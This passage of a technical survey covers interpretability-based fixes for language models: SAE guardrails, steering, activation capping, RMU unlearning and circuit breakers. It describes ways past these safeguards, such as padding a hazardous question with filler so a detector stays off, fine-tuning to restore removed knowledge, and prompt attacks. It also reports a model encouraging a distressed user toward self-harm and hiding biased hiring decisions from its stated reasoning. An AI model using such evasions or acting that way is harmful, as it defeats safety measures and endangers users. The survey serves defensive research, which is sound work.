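The trigger worked even with features chosen by label alone. The researchers searched a public database of feature descriptions for "Biology", took the 20 most relevant features, and again did better than RMU, although they had to try several thresholds to find a good one. A label that only partly describes what a feature does can apparently still be good enough for choosing features that detect a subject.

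### What the trigger has to get right

Muhamed and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of the Wikipedia passages used to calibrate it fall at or below it, which means about 5% of those passages may trigger the guardrail. The false-alarm rate in real use depends on what users ask, and it could be much higher for an assistant that serves biology students. The retention test for the biology guardrail covers history, geography, computer science and human aging. The model lost answers only in human aging, the subject closest to biology, where it kept 97.6%. Questions about ordinary virology or genetics would be a much harder test of whether the guardrail can tell dangerous biology from the rest.

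The paper includes a theorem that a simple threshold on the share of flagged tokens catches the largest possible number of hazardous texts at any permitted false-alarm rate, provided that share tends to be higher in hazardous texts (in the sense of stochastic dominance). As stated, that condition is too weak. Suppose ordinary texts are split equally among low, middle and high shares, while 60% of hazardous texts have a middle share and 40% a high one. If a third of ordinary texts may be false alarms, a threshold can flag only the high shares and catches 40% of the hazardous texts, whereas flagging only the middle shares would catch 60%. A threshold is the best rule based on the share only if a higher share is always at least as strong a sign of hazard, which should be checked on data.

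Dividing by the length of the input creates another weakness. If a user puts the 20-token virology question after 180 tokens of unrelated text that activates none of the selected features, the share drops from 45% to 4.5%, and the guardrail stays off. An operator could instead calculate the share over short stretches of text, but it would vary more and probably cause more false alarms.

The trigger also depends on the model's activations staying roughly the same. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the hazardous test questions themselves and then applied the guardrail. Accuracy rose gradually over ten passes through the questions, though more slowly than it did for the model treated with RMU.

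Clamping may add little once a trigger has identified a request as hazardous. The operator could instead have the system refuse, which users would understand more easily than a confident wrong answer or gibberish. How well such a fix works depends almost entirely on how well the trigger detects hazardous requests, so engineers should compare the guardrail with other detectors as well as with other ways of removing knowledge.

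### Understanding French without producing it

Multiple-choice tests measure only one use of a model's knowledge, selecting the right answer. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tests several uses of the same knowledge separately. The researchers suppressed features specific to one language in Gemma 3 and measured whether the model could still produce, understand and translate that language. Suppressing a single French feature stopped the model from producing French but did not impair its comprehension of French or its general reasoning scores.

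The researchers conclude that such edits bias a model's output without changing its knowledge. The evidence is good for French, because the same edited model still demonstrates the knowledge that it no longer expresses. They also ask whether edits to neurons, and perhaps even fine-tuning, work the same way, but evidence from one language feature isn't enough to answer that.

Muhamed and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B on news articles, then used Dynamic SAE Guardrails to try to remove the articles' content. The model's score on questions about the articles fell by 98.5%, but its score for reproducing them word for word fell by only 44.2%. With books, the figures were 94.7% and 44.7%. Someone who tested the model only with questions would have concluded that almost none of the content remained.

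Whether a shallow edit is good enough depends on the fault. For the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, an edit that suppresses production and leaves comprehension alone would be close to ideal, since nobody wanted the model to stop understanding Russian. Such an edit may not be enough for dangerous knowledge, because a model that can't write out a laboratory procedure but still understands one might tell a user which step in a draft is wrong.

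A developer who claims to have removed a capability should therefore say which uses of it are gone. A low score on one kind of question is evidence only about that kind. Low scores on tests of translation, error-spotting and completion would support a broader claim, and a claim that the knowledge itself is gone would require evidence that nobody can easily bring it back. That last claim is false for SAE clamping at run time, because the weights haven't changed and switching off the clamp restores the original model. Some methods, including the one in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (2025), use SAE features to decide how to change the weights. Whether the knowledge is gone after such a change is unknown until someone tests it. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes one such test, which tries to restore the supposedly deleted features inside the model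 without retraining it.

### An unwanted habit in generated code

Sieve, a project from December 2024, used features to stop a language model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for matching patterns in text, so it didn't matter whether the model still knew how to write them. The company Benchify was using language models to write fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to look for bugs. It wanted tests without regular expressions, but the models kept using them. *Sam Marks's Shortform* describes how Benchify had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Strengthening the instruction about regular expressions made the model neglect other instructions.

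The Sieve researchers trained SAEs on Llama 3.1 8B's activations from Python code. They found features that detected regular expressions, and steered the model away from using them when those features were active. Tilde Research's published description of the SAEs, *sieve_coding*, reports that training took about nine hours on one high-end processor and advises against using them for general purposes. Marks reports that the features worked better than directions found by training classifiers on examples the researchers had collected, and had fewer side effects than he expected. This is probably partly because the edit does nothing when the features are inactive, whereas an extra sentence in a prompt is present on every request.

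Marks said that, if the results held up, Sieve was the first known use of SAEs on a problem someone had come across in practice, but he had doubts about how far it would generalize. He thought a skilled person might have produced good enough examples to train a better classifier, and gave about a 30% chance that the researchers had simply been unlucky with theirs. He also guessed that larger models would follow long instructions well enough to make the method unnecessary for this problem.

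In the discussion, someone asked why Benchify couldn't generate code and discard any that contained a regular expression, which the researchers hadn't considered. If a model breaks one rule in 10% of its answers, getting a usable answer this way takes an average of 1.11 attempts. With twenty independent rules, each broken 10% of the time, it takes 8.2 attempts, and an edit that reduced each failure rate to 1% would bring that down to 1.2. Discarding therefore looks better for a single unwanted behavior, unless it appears in nearly every answer. Benchify had not put the feature-based repair into production.

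Of the repairs in this section, Sieve is the most like a software patch, mainly because the fault it fixes is precisely defined. A short program can check whether code contains a regular expression, and running the tests shows whether they still work. That precision also allows simpler fixes, so the researchers expected steering to be most useful for faults that no such program can detect.

### Training the dictionary on what drives predictions

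Most SAEs cover one layer, which the engineer picks before training. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ScopeSAE* that this is one reason features often don't clearly connect to behavior, since the layer that matters most differs from token to token. For each token, they use attribution to estimate how much each layer's activation contributes to the log-probability of the next token. After putting the layers on a common scale, they choose the one with the highest score and train a single SAE on the chosen activations. They hope to get features with cleaner effects from the start, instead of screening a finished dictionary for features with few side effects.

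In Llama 3.2 1B, Zeng and colleagues amplified or suppressed features associated with helpful or harmful replies and had GPT-4o compare the results with the unedited replies. Amplifying helpful features won 62.5% of comparisons, and suppressing them won 35.0%. For harmful features, amplifying won 35.7% and suppressing won 62.9%. Of the five methods compared, only theirs produced the expected direction in all four tests. With a standard TopK SAE, for instance, suppressing harmful features won only 40%. They also report that side effects grew least with their method as they made the edits stronger.

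The other methods' win rates are all multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 comparisons each. If ScopeSAE was tested on a similar number of comparisons, each rate has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single rate. The result also concerns a general preference for helpful replies in a small model, rather than a specific fault that needed fixing.

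Repairing a model with ScopeSAE would take more computation than clamping a feature in a fixed layer, because the operator has to calculate gradients at each token to know which layer to edit. Passing activations through ScopeSAE also changes the model even when no feature is edited. With 64 active features, the model predicted the next token better from the reconstructions than from the original activations, with an average loss 0.20 lower. Zeng and colleagues present this as an advantage, which it is for prediction, but an engineer who wants to change one behavior and keep everything else would have to add the leftover ε back. Otherwise, the repair would also remove whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

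## Steering activations while the model runs

Steering adds the same vector αv to the residual stream on every input. This is simpler than clamping a feature, where the size of the change depends on how active the feature already is. The difficult part is choosing the vector v, where to add it, and the strength α.

### Building the vector

Most steering vectors come from texts that differ in little besides the behavior of interest. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) built one for refusal from 100 ordinary instructions, such as a request to explain dark matter. They followed each instruction with typical openings of a refusal ("Sorry, I can't") and of a compliant reply ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They recorded activations only on these openings.

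The usual next step is to take the difference between the two sets' averages. Lee and colleagues instead centered the activations and took their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. This calculation doesn't use the labels, so it can find a direction unrelated to the behavior. Suppose two refusals give the activations (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two compliant replies give (−1, 5) and (−1, −5), where the first coordinate reflects the behavior and the second reflects the topic. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), which follows the behavior, but the first principal component is (0, 1), which follows the topic. Centering each same-topic pair on its own midpoint removes the topic, so the first principal component then follows the behavior.

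A steering vector can also be the direction of a sparse-autoencoder feature. Anthropic used one to make Claude 3 Sonnet keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. This method needs no contrasting examples, but someone has to train the autoencoder and find the right feature.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on two Gemma 2 chat models, using 500 concepts at each of four locations. The task was to make a model work a given concept into its answers. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Steering with differences of averages did better than steering with SAE features.

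Jørgensen and Hansen narrowed the gap by choosing features differently. They kept the features that best matched the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and that seemed likely to affect the output. These features steered almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, though still not as well as prompting. This suggests that many of the directions were usable and the problem was how the features had been labeled. But the method loses the main convenience of SAE features because it needs labeled texts, and anyone who has those could compute a difference of averages instead.

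### Layer, position and dose

No formula gives the best layer, so researchers try several. Lee and colleagues searched by hand for the layers and strength at which to apply their refusal vector. They also had to decide which tokens to steer. Adding the vector to the user's question as well as the reply may change how the model reads the question, so the answer can change for reasons that have little to do with the intended behavior.

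Weak steering may not change the output, as with most of Phi's sign errors, because a model that always picks the most probable word keeps writing the same one until the steering is strong enough to make another word more probable.

Large doses cause a different problem. Each part of a layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If h has length 10 and v is a perpendicular direction of length 1, a dose of 6 leaves the original content at 86% of its former size, and a dose of 50 leaves it at 20%. That content includes the question, the grammar of the sentence so far and the facts needed for the answer. Steering works only if some dose is large enough to change the behavior but small enough that shrinking this content doesn't ruin the text.

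AxBench's scoring penalizes steering that is too weak to bring in the concept or so strong that the reply stops being fluent. Another language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and is fluent, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths for each feature because they didn't expect one strength to suit every feature.

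### Anthropic's test of 29 features

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure all this on a commercial model. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and political ideology, at strengths from −20 to 20. Scores on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, stayed fairly steady between −5 and 5 but fell sharply beyond that range. The same range worked for all 29 features, although the units are specific to that study and don't carry over to other models.

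Within that range, the researchers measured bias with BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers. Setting a feature labeled "Multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Raising a feature labeled "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased gender bias by 10%, contrary to what the label might suggest. It also increased age bias, which the researchers had not targeted, by 13%.

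Steering also had unexpected effects on answers to political questions. Steering with a feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as expected, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. Steering with the immigration feature increased anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%. Anthropic concluded that the texts on which a feature is active don't reliably predict its effects.

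The most promising result was that steering the "Multiple perspectives" feature or another for neutrality tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. With 29 features and many outcomes, a few good results could appear by chance, especially since the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. A reduction across nine categories is harder to explain by chance, but it still needed a test on new questions. In a small comparison, changing the prompt had effects about as strong and specific as steering did.

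Later work has found more such side effects. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that ablating features tied to race bias reduced it substantially for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones. It also reports that interventions aimed at education bias reduced gender bias but increased race bias. The problem extends beyond SAE features. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one bias can worsen others, and notes that nobody had tested BiasEdit, which edits a small subset of a model's weights, for this effect.

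### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Some biases can be tested more directly than with a benchmark of stereotypes. If a model screens resumes, replacing a name that suggests a White candidate with one that suggests a Black candidate should not change how often the model recommends an interview. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this test on real IT resumes.

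The models showed almost no bias when a simple prompt warned against discrimination. The researchers then added ordinary details about the employer, such as its name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Adding details about Meta raised the gap in interview rates for Mistral Small 24B from 2% to 11%. Across the models and scenarios, gaps reached 12%, and they always favored Black over White candidates and women over men. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) later found the same pattern in six models, where all 22 detected gender biases favored women and all 21 detected race biases favored minority groups.

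Karvonen and Marks examined 63 resumes on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's stated reasoning never mentioned either, so reading it did not reveal the bias.

For their repair, they computed a direction u for race and another for gender from a separate set of artificial decision problems. They scaled each coordinate by how much it normally varies and set the length of u to 1. At every layer and token, they then moved the reading along each direction to a neutral value b:

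h' = h − (u·h − b)u

b is the midpoint between the two groups' average readings. If those averages are 7 and 9, every activation ends up with a reading of 8. Ordinary projection would set the reading to 0, which neither group normally produces. That simpler edit worked on two models in early tests but left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers, possibly because their activations are unusually large.

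The edit reduced bias to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all of them. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni network, although the directions had not been computed from such clues. In settings without bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8%. MMLU scores fell by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B, the last of which is a large drop for an edit meant to fix one task.

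This is one of the better cases for an internal fix, because prompting had failed on the same resumes. The evidence is limited, though. A small difference between groups can hide changes that cancel out. For example, if swapping names turns five rejections into interviews and five interviews into rejections, the measured bias is zero. All the resumes came from one field, and the later finding about technical and manual jobs is a good reason to test others. MMLU is also a poor measure of performance on tasks that require the model to know someone's gender, such as choosing pronouns in a translation. An operator could avoid affecting those tasks by applying the edit only to hiring requests.

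### Steering only when a detector fires

Lee and colleagues automated that kind of selection. Adding their refusal vector to every input made models refuse harmless requests too, so they computed another vector, c, from harmful and harmless prompts and used it as a detector:

h' = h + f·αv

Here f is 1 when the detector fires and 0 otherwise. The detector computes the cosine similarity between h and the projection of h onto c, then checks whether it is above or below a threshold θ. If we leave out a nonlinear step that the method adds in practice, this similarity is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. For h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), it is 0.6. An automatic search picks the layer, the threshold and whether the detector should fire above or below it. After the detector fires, the system adds the refusal vector on every later forward pass, which is each time the network runs to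 produce another token.

In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, the search produced a rule that triggers steering when a prompt's similarity to the "harmful" vector is below 0.048. Harmful prompts were therefore less aligned with that vector than harmless ones. A detector can still use the vector because it only has to separate the two groups, but the similarity can't be read as a measure of how harmful a request is.

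The researchers tested the method on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests that they had not used to build it. The table shows the share of requests each model refused before and after the intervention.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

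Llama 2 Chat 13B, whose developers trained it heavily for safety, refused 88.4% of the same harmful requests and 3.0% of the harmless ones. When the detector stays off, the steered model computes what it did before, so steering can reduce its general ability only on requests that trigger the detector. But the harmless requests were easy to recognize, such as one that asked for two countries that use the euro. Questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, would probably cause more false alarms.

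Operators can combine detectors so that a model refuses both hate speech and legal questions, or reverse one so that a health assistant refuses everything except health questions. Reversing a detector worked on kinds of request not used to build it, though it worked better when the permitted subject was very different from the others. It also beat prompting in most of these tests. Prompting did better on AxBench, but the task there was to make models mention something, which chat models already do well when asked.

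### Keeping an activation in its normal range

Capping needs no separate detector, because it corrects the same reading that triggers it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used it to stop chat models from drifting out of their usual character. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed close to their normal behavior when helping with code or writing, but drifted when users confided emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B encouraged a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

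To measure the drift, the researchers had models answer 240 questions as themselves and while playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. The Assistant Axis is the average activation for the model's normal answers minus the average for answers fully in character. With v as this axis and τ as the lowest permitted reading, capping changes an activation as follows:

h' = h − v·min(v·h − τ, 0)

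The axis v must be scaled to length 1, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) specifies. If τ = 4, a reading of 6 does not change, because min(6 − 4, 0) = 0. A reading of 1 gives min(1 − 4, 0) = −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the reading to 4. Ordinary steering with α = 3 would also raise the reading of 6 to 9.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Capping one layer had too little effect, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They used 1,100 prompts telling the model to play a character who would help with something harmful. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60%, with no overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Unedited models gave harmful responses to between 65% and 89% of such prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave harmful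 responses to roughly 26% to 35%. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, which makes the trade-off look somewhat better than it would on new tests.

The threshold is easy to get wrong when copying the method. Lu and colleagues set it at the 25th percentile of their recorded readings, which they say is about where the average normal answer lies. But normal answers should have higher readings than most in-character ones, which made up much of the data. The description therefore makes sense only if they counted percentiles down from the Assistant end. Counting from the other end would give a much weaker cap.

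None of the four ability tests covers fiction, although poets and bards are among the characters farthest from the Assistant. In one conversation, the capped Qwen still played an insider trader but steered the user toward legal alternatives. That example doesn't show whether it could still write a convincing villain.

The cap's effect also depends on language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) computed the axis separately in 31 languages for Qwen 3 32B. The other axes' cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. They then compared the model's normal state in each language with a threshold set in English, and only English was above it. The cap would therefore alter the model's ordinary answers in all 30 other languages, and would generally move them furthest in languages with little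 text online. Yoo and colleagues did not measure how much this would hurt the answers, and no human checked their machine translations.

The English axis transfers to other languages better than the threshold does. In tests across nine languages, steering strongly toward the Assistant end reduced the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to about 23%, and at that strength the English axis worked about as well as each language's own axis. An operator might get most of the benefit by keeping the English axis and setting a separate threshold τ for each language, although nobody has tested this.

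Drift may also have a simpler remedy that doesn't require access to the model's activations. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift in long coding sessions across 23 frontier models and finds that inserting a single piece of anchoring text largely restores their usual manner. However, restoring a style of speaking is not the same as resisting a user who is trying to get harmful help.

### Running the fix on every forward pass

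These fixes don't change the model's weights, so the operator can switch one off at any time, adjust its strength for a particular customer, or apply the hiring edit to one service and not another.

The arithmetic takes little compute. For a residual stream of about 5,000 numbers, measuring a reading and adding a multiple of v takes around 20,000 operations. Capping eight layers takes about 160,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 64 billion for running a model with 32 billion parameters. Maintaining the software around the model is harder. Every server has to apply the right vector at the right layers, and a server that skips the step will still produce fluent answers, so users may not notice that the fix is missing.

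An operator can test whether the software is applying a cap correctly because the operation, unlike good behavior, has an exact specification. Immediately after the cap runs, no reading at the capped layer should be below τ, apart from rounding error. This test can't show that the cap makes the answers any safer.

Plain steering adds the same αv to the layer's output at every token, so a developer can avoid the extra step by storing αv in the model file as a constant, if the architecture has a place for one. Capping and conditional steering depend on the input, so a constant can't replace them.

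The vectors and thresholds are also specific to one set of weights. When the developer releases a new version of the model, someone has to measure them again and repeat the tests, even if the code that applies them hasn't changed. Fixes that run together need to be tested as a group. When Lee and colleagues combined rules that added refusals with rules that removed them, the added refusals generally became less reliable. Lu and colleagues list putting activation capping into production as an open challenge.

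## Retraining a model to reroute its representations

A company that publishes a model's weights can't make others run a steering step, so any fix has to be in the weights. Rerouting fine-tunes the weights with a loss that depends on the model's activations, where ordinary fine-tuning uses its answers. Researchers choose where the activations should go on unwanted inputs, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to move the activations toward that target.

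### Pushing hazardous text toward a random vector

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), the method that Farrell and colleagues compared with SAE clamping. They wanted to remove knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks. They used biology papers and material from GitHub as the hazardous text, and Wikipedia as the ordinary text. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure that the benefit would justify the harm to the model's general abilities.

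The method uses two copies of the model, one frozen and one in training. At a chosen layer, let h be the frozen copy's activation at some token and h' the trained copy's activation at the same token. The researchers draw a random vector u of length 1, keep it fixed throughout, and minimize

L_forget = average of ‖h' − c·u‖² over hazardous text

L_retain = average of ‖h' − h‖² over ordinary text

L = L_forget + α·L_retain

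Here c sets the length of the target vector, and α sets how much the retain term counts.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (2, 1) has a squared distance of 4² + 7² = 65 from the target. Adding (4, 7) to every activation would remove that loss, but it would also move ordinary tokens just as far and add 65α to the total. To make both terms small, the model has to learn to recognize hazardous text and change only those activations.

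Li and colleagues changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. They found that later layers have difficulty processing very long activation vectors from early in the network. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) saw this effect in Zephyr 7B, one of the published RMU models. On hazardous prompts, its activations grew much longer at the targeted layer and it wrote gibberish. Arditi and Chughtai describe the main effect as flooding the residual stream with junk. Part of the knowledge remained out of reach even without the junk, so some of the effect went deeper.

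They suggest an explanation for the deeper part. The published code changes the vector each MLP neuron writes but not the weights that determine when the neuron is active, so neurons that used to help with virology may now write junk. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. If it is right, RMU is triggered largely by neurons the model already had, and any harmless subject that relies on the same neurons is at risk of disruption.

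### What RMU removed

The table shows scores before and after RMU. The first two result columns give the percentage of hazardous questions answered correctly (guessing would score 25%). MT-Bench measures how well a model converses and follows instructions.

| Model | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
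| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Three earlier removal methods did much worse on Zephyr. They left its hazardous biology score between 43.8% and 59.5% and still lowered its MMLU score to between 40.7% and 51.2%.

Although overall MMLU scores changed little, RMU sharply lowered scores in virology and computer security. It preserved performance in college biology and college computer science, but Li and colleagues say it unlearns too much. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so a 30-point drop in each of two would lower an equally weighted average by only about one point.

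RMU may also affect how often a model refuses. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that an RMU model refused less often than the model it came from. A developer who removed hazardous knowledge with RMU would therefore need to test refusals again, even though neither loss term measures refusals.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its newer method scores lower than RMU on hazardous knowledge and slightly higher on MMLU, on both Llama-3 8B and Yi 34B. The researchers who ran this comparison also developed the method, so they have an interest in the result. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), an outside test of eight removal methods including RMU and circuit breakers, found that some of the removal was superficial.

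### Circuit breakers

RMU targets what a model knows about a subject. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, extended the idea to harmful answers in general. Refusal training teaches a model to decline, but a user who gets past the refusal can still get the harmful answer. Zou and colleagues argue that the model must pass through certain internal states to write harmful text, whatever trick the user tries, so training that makes those states unusable wouldn't need to anticipate the trick. The argument depends on the training examples covering all the states that lead to harmful text.

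Their main method, representation rerouting, again compares a frozen copy with a trained one:

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h')) on harmful text

L_r = ‖h' − h‖ on harmless text

L = c_s·L_s + c_r·L_r

The first term penalizes similarity between the new activation and the old one. It reaches zero when the two are perpendicular, and rotating the new activation further doesn't reduce it. Unlike RMU's loss, this loss doesn't specify a target for the new activation. When Zou and colleagues tried a version of RMU's loss in their setup, training failed to converge.

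The two weights change during training. At step t of T,

c_s = α(1 − t/2T) and c_r = αt/2T

so training begins by concentrating on the harmful text and ends by weighting the two terms equally. For Llama-3 8B, α was 10 and T was 150.

Take step 75, where c_s = 7.5 and c_r = 2.5. The program runs a batch of harmful text and a batch of harmless text through both copies and records activations at layers 10 and 20. Suppose, in two coordinates, that a harmful token has h = (3, 4) in the frozen copy and h' = (4, 3) in the trained one. Their cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96. A harmless token has moved from (1, 2) to (1.3, 2.4), a distance of 0.5. The loss is

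7.5 × 0.96 + 2.5 × 0.5 = 8.45

For the harmful token, the loss falls fastest when h' moves along (0.6, −0.8). A move of length 1 takes h' to (4.6, 2.2) and lowers the cosine to about 0.89. For the harmless token, the loss falls fastest when the activation moves back toward (1, 2), perhaps to (1.24, 2.32), which is 0.4 away. With both changes, the loss falls to about 7.65. But the program can move activations only by adjusting weights that both tokens pass through. The two moves may conflict, in which case the step is a compromise between them.

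Zou and colleagues trained only small LoRA matrices added to layers 0 through 20, which took 20 minutes on one high-end processor. A model that refuses well rarely enters the harmful state, so their training examples included harmful replies without the requests that would have prompted a refusal. For Llama-3, they also added ordinary refusals to the texts whose representations the training was meant to preserve. Leaving the refusals out made the model somewhat more robust but reduced its capabilities.

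### What the circuit breakers cost

The researchers tested direct harmful requests and nine kinds of attack. Averaged over all ten, the share of requests that produced harmful answers fell from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama-3 8B. MT-Bench scores fell by less than 0.1, and average scores on six standard benchmarks fell by at most half a point. Scores on one of the six, HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose plausible continuations, fell by about 2 points for both models.

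Retraining raised the refusal rate on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3. Both new rates are well below the 10.6% of a Mistral model trained against attacks and the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus. But a developer deciding whether to use the fix would compare the same model before and after retraining, and Llama-3's false refusals nearly tripled, from 11 to 31.

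Other researchers later found ways past circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues had limited the original paper's claim to single-turn conversations and content that a model should never produce, and had suggested combining rerouting with other defenses.

One such defense is a probe that reads activations while the model writes and replaces the answer with a refusal if any token looks harmful. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same examples and set their thresholds to give about as many false refusals as rerouting. Over five of the tests, the better probe allowed harmful answers 14.3% of the time on Mistral, compared with 11.2% for rerouting. On Llama-3 the figures were 6.8% and 3.1%. The probe achieved most of rerouting's reduction in harmful answers without changing the model's weights. However, the probe had an easier test, because none of the attacks were designed to evade it.

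### Suppressing chosen features

RMU and circuit breakers move the whole activation vector. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes such methods as "feature-agnostic", because a vector for a sentence about viruses also encodes grammar and general biology. Two methods from 2025 use sparse autoencoders to make the change more selective.

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) first selects features that are active on many more tokens of hazardous text than of harmless text, then discards those whose total activation isn't much greater on the hazardous text. It then trains LoRA matrices using a loss with three terms. The first is the average activation of the selected features on hazardous text, plus a multiple of the average activation over all features. The second is RMU's retain term, applied to harmless text on related subjects. The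 third applies the same penalty at the final layer to 20 sentences about the subject, to keep the model's writing coherent.

In the earlier example of an activation with f₁ = 2 and f₂ = 1.5, CRISP would push f₂ toward zero if it selected the second feature, whereas RMU would move the entire vector. CRISP puts much less pressure on f₁ than RMU does, although nothing holds f₁ at exactly 2 on hazardous text.

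Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and used separate validation questions to pick the best. The table gives their results for biology. "Other biology" combines high school and college questions, and fluency is scored from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Other biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | Unmodified | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
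| | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Unmodified | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

CRISP's clearest advantage is in ordinary biology, where Llama lost 9 points with RMU and less than 3 with CRISP. CRISP still made the model noticeably less fluent. The fluency prompts included harmless topics such as genetics, so users with legitimate questions would probably see worse writing.

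CRISP's better fluency may not come entirely from its choice of features. Its training uses 20 sentences written by Claude Sonnet 4, which also wrote the test prompts and graded the answers. RMU has no comparable training term. Adding one to RMU would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of features.

The cybersecurity results are weaker. CRISP lowered Llama's hazardous score from 41.0% to 29.4%, but it also lowered Llama's MMLU score by 2.3 points, while RMU left it unchanged. Gemma began at 33.9%, so there was little to remove. On Ashuach and colleagues' overall score, which combines forgetting, retention and writing quality, the unmodified Gemma (52.6) did better than the CRISP version (49.0). The scores on harmless computer science are all whole percentages, which suggests the test had 100 questions, so differences of one to three points mean little.

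Some of the selected features had misleading labels. One feature chosen for hazardous biology was labeled as being about flowers, and another as being about financial crises. But the flower feature was also active on text about viral replication, and the financial one on text about poisoning and terrorism. CRISP had found a real connection that the labels didn't mention. However, its training might also affect what the model writes about flowers, and a biology test wouldn't detect that.

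### Steering the weight changes themselves

SSPU, the method in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections*, keeps RMU's basic plan and uses features to constrain it. It ranks features by their activation on hazardous text, then builds a "relevant" subspace from the directions of the highest-ranked features and an "irrelevant" subspace from those of the lowest-ranked. Each subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding its chosen directions.

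Training then pushes hazardous activations toward a random vector that lies in the irrelevant subspace. It keeps RMU's retain term and adds a penalty on the weights:

L_reg = sum of ‖(I − UUᵀ)(p − p₀)‖²

Here p₀ and p are a set of weights before and after training, and the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the relevant subspace. The matrix I − UUᵀ removes the part of a change that lies in that subspace, so the penalty applies only to the rest. If the direction (1, 0) spanned the relevant subspace, the penalty for a change of (3, 0.5) would be 0.25, all from the second coordinate.

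The researchers tested SSPU on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with hazardous cybersecurity questions:

| Method | Hazardous cybersecurity | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 37.6 | 56.8 | 49.2 | 43.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.1 | 50.9 | 46.4 | 0.8 |
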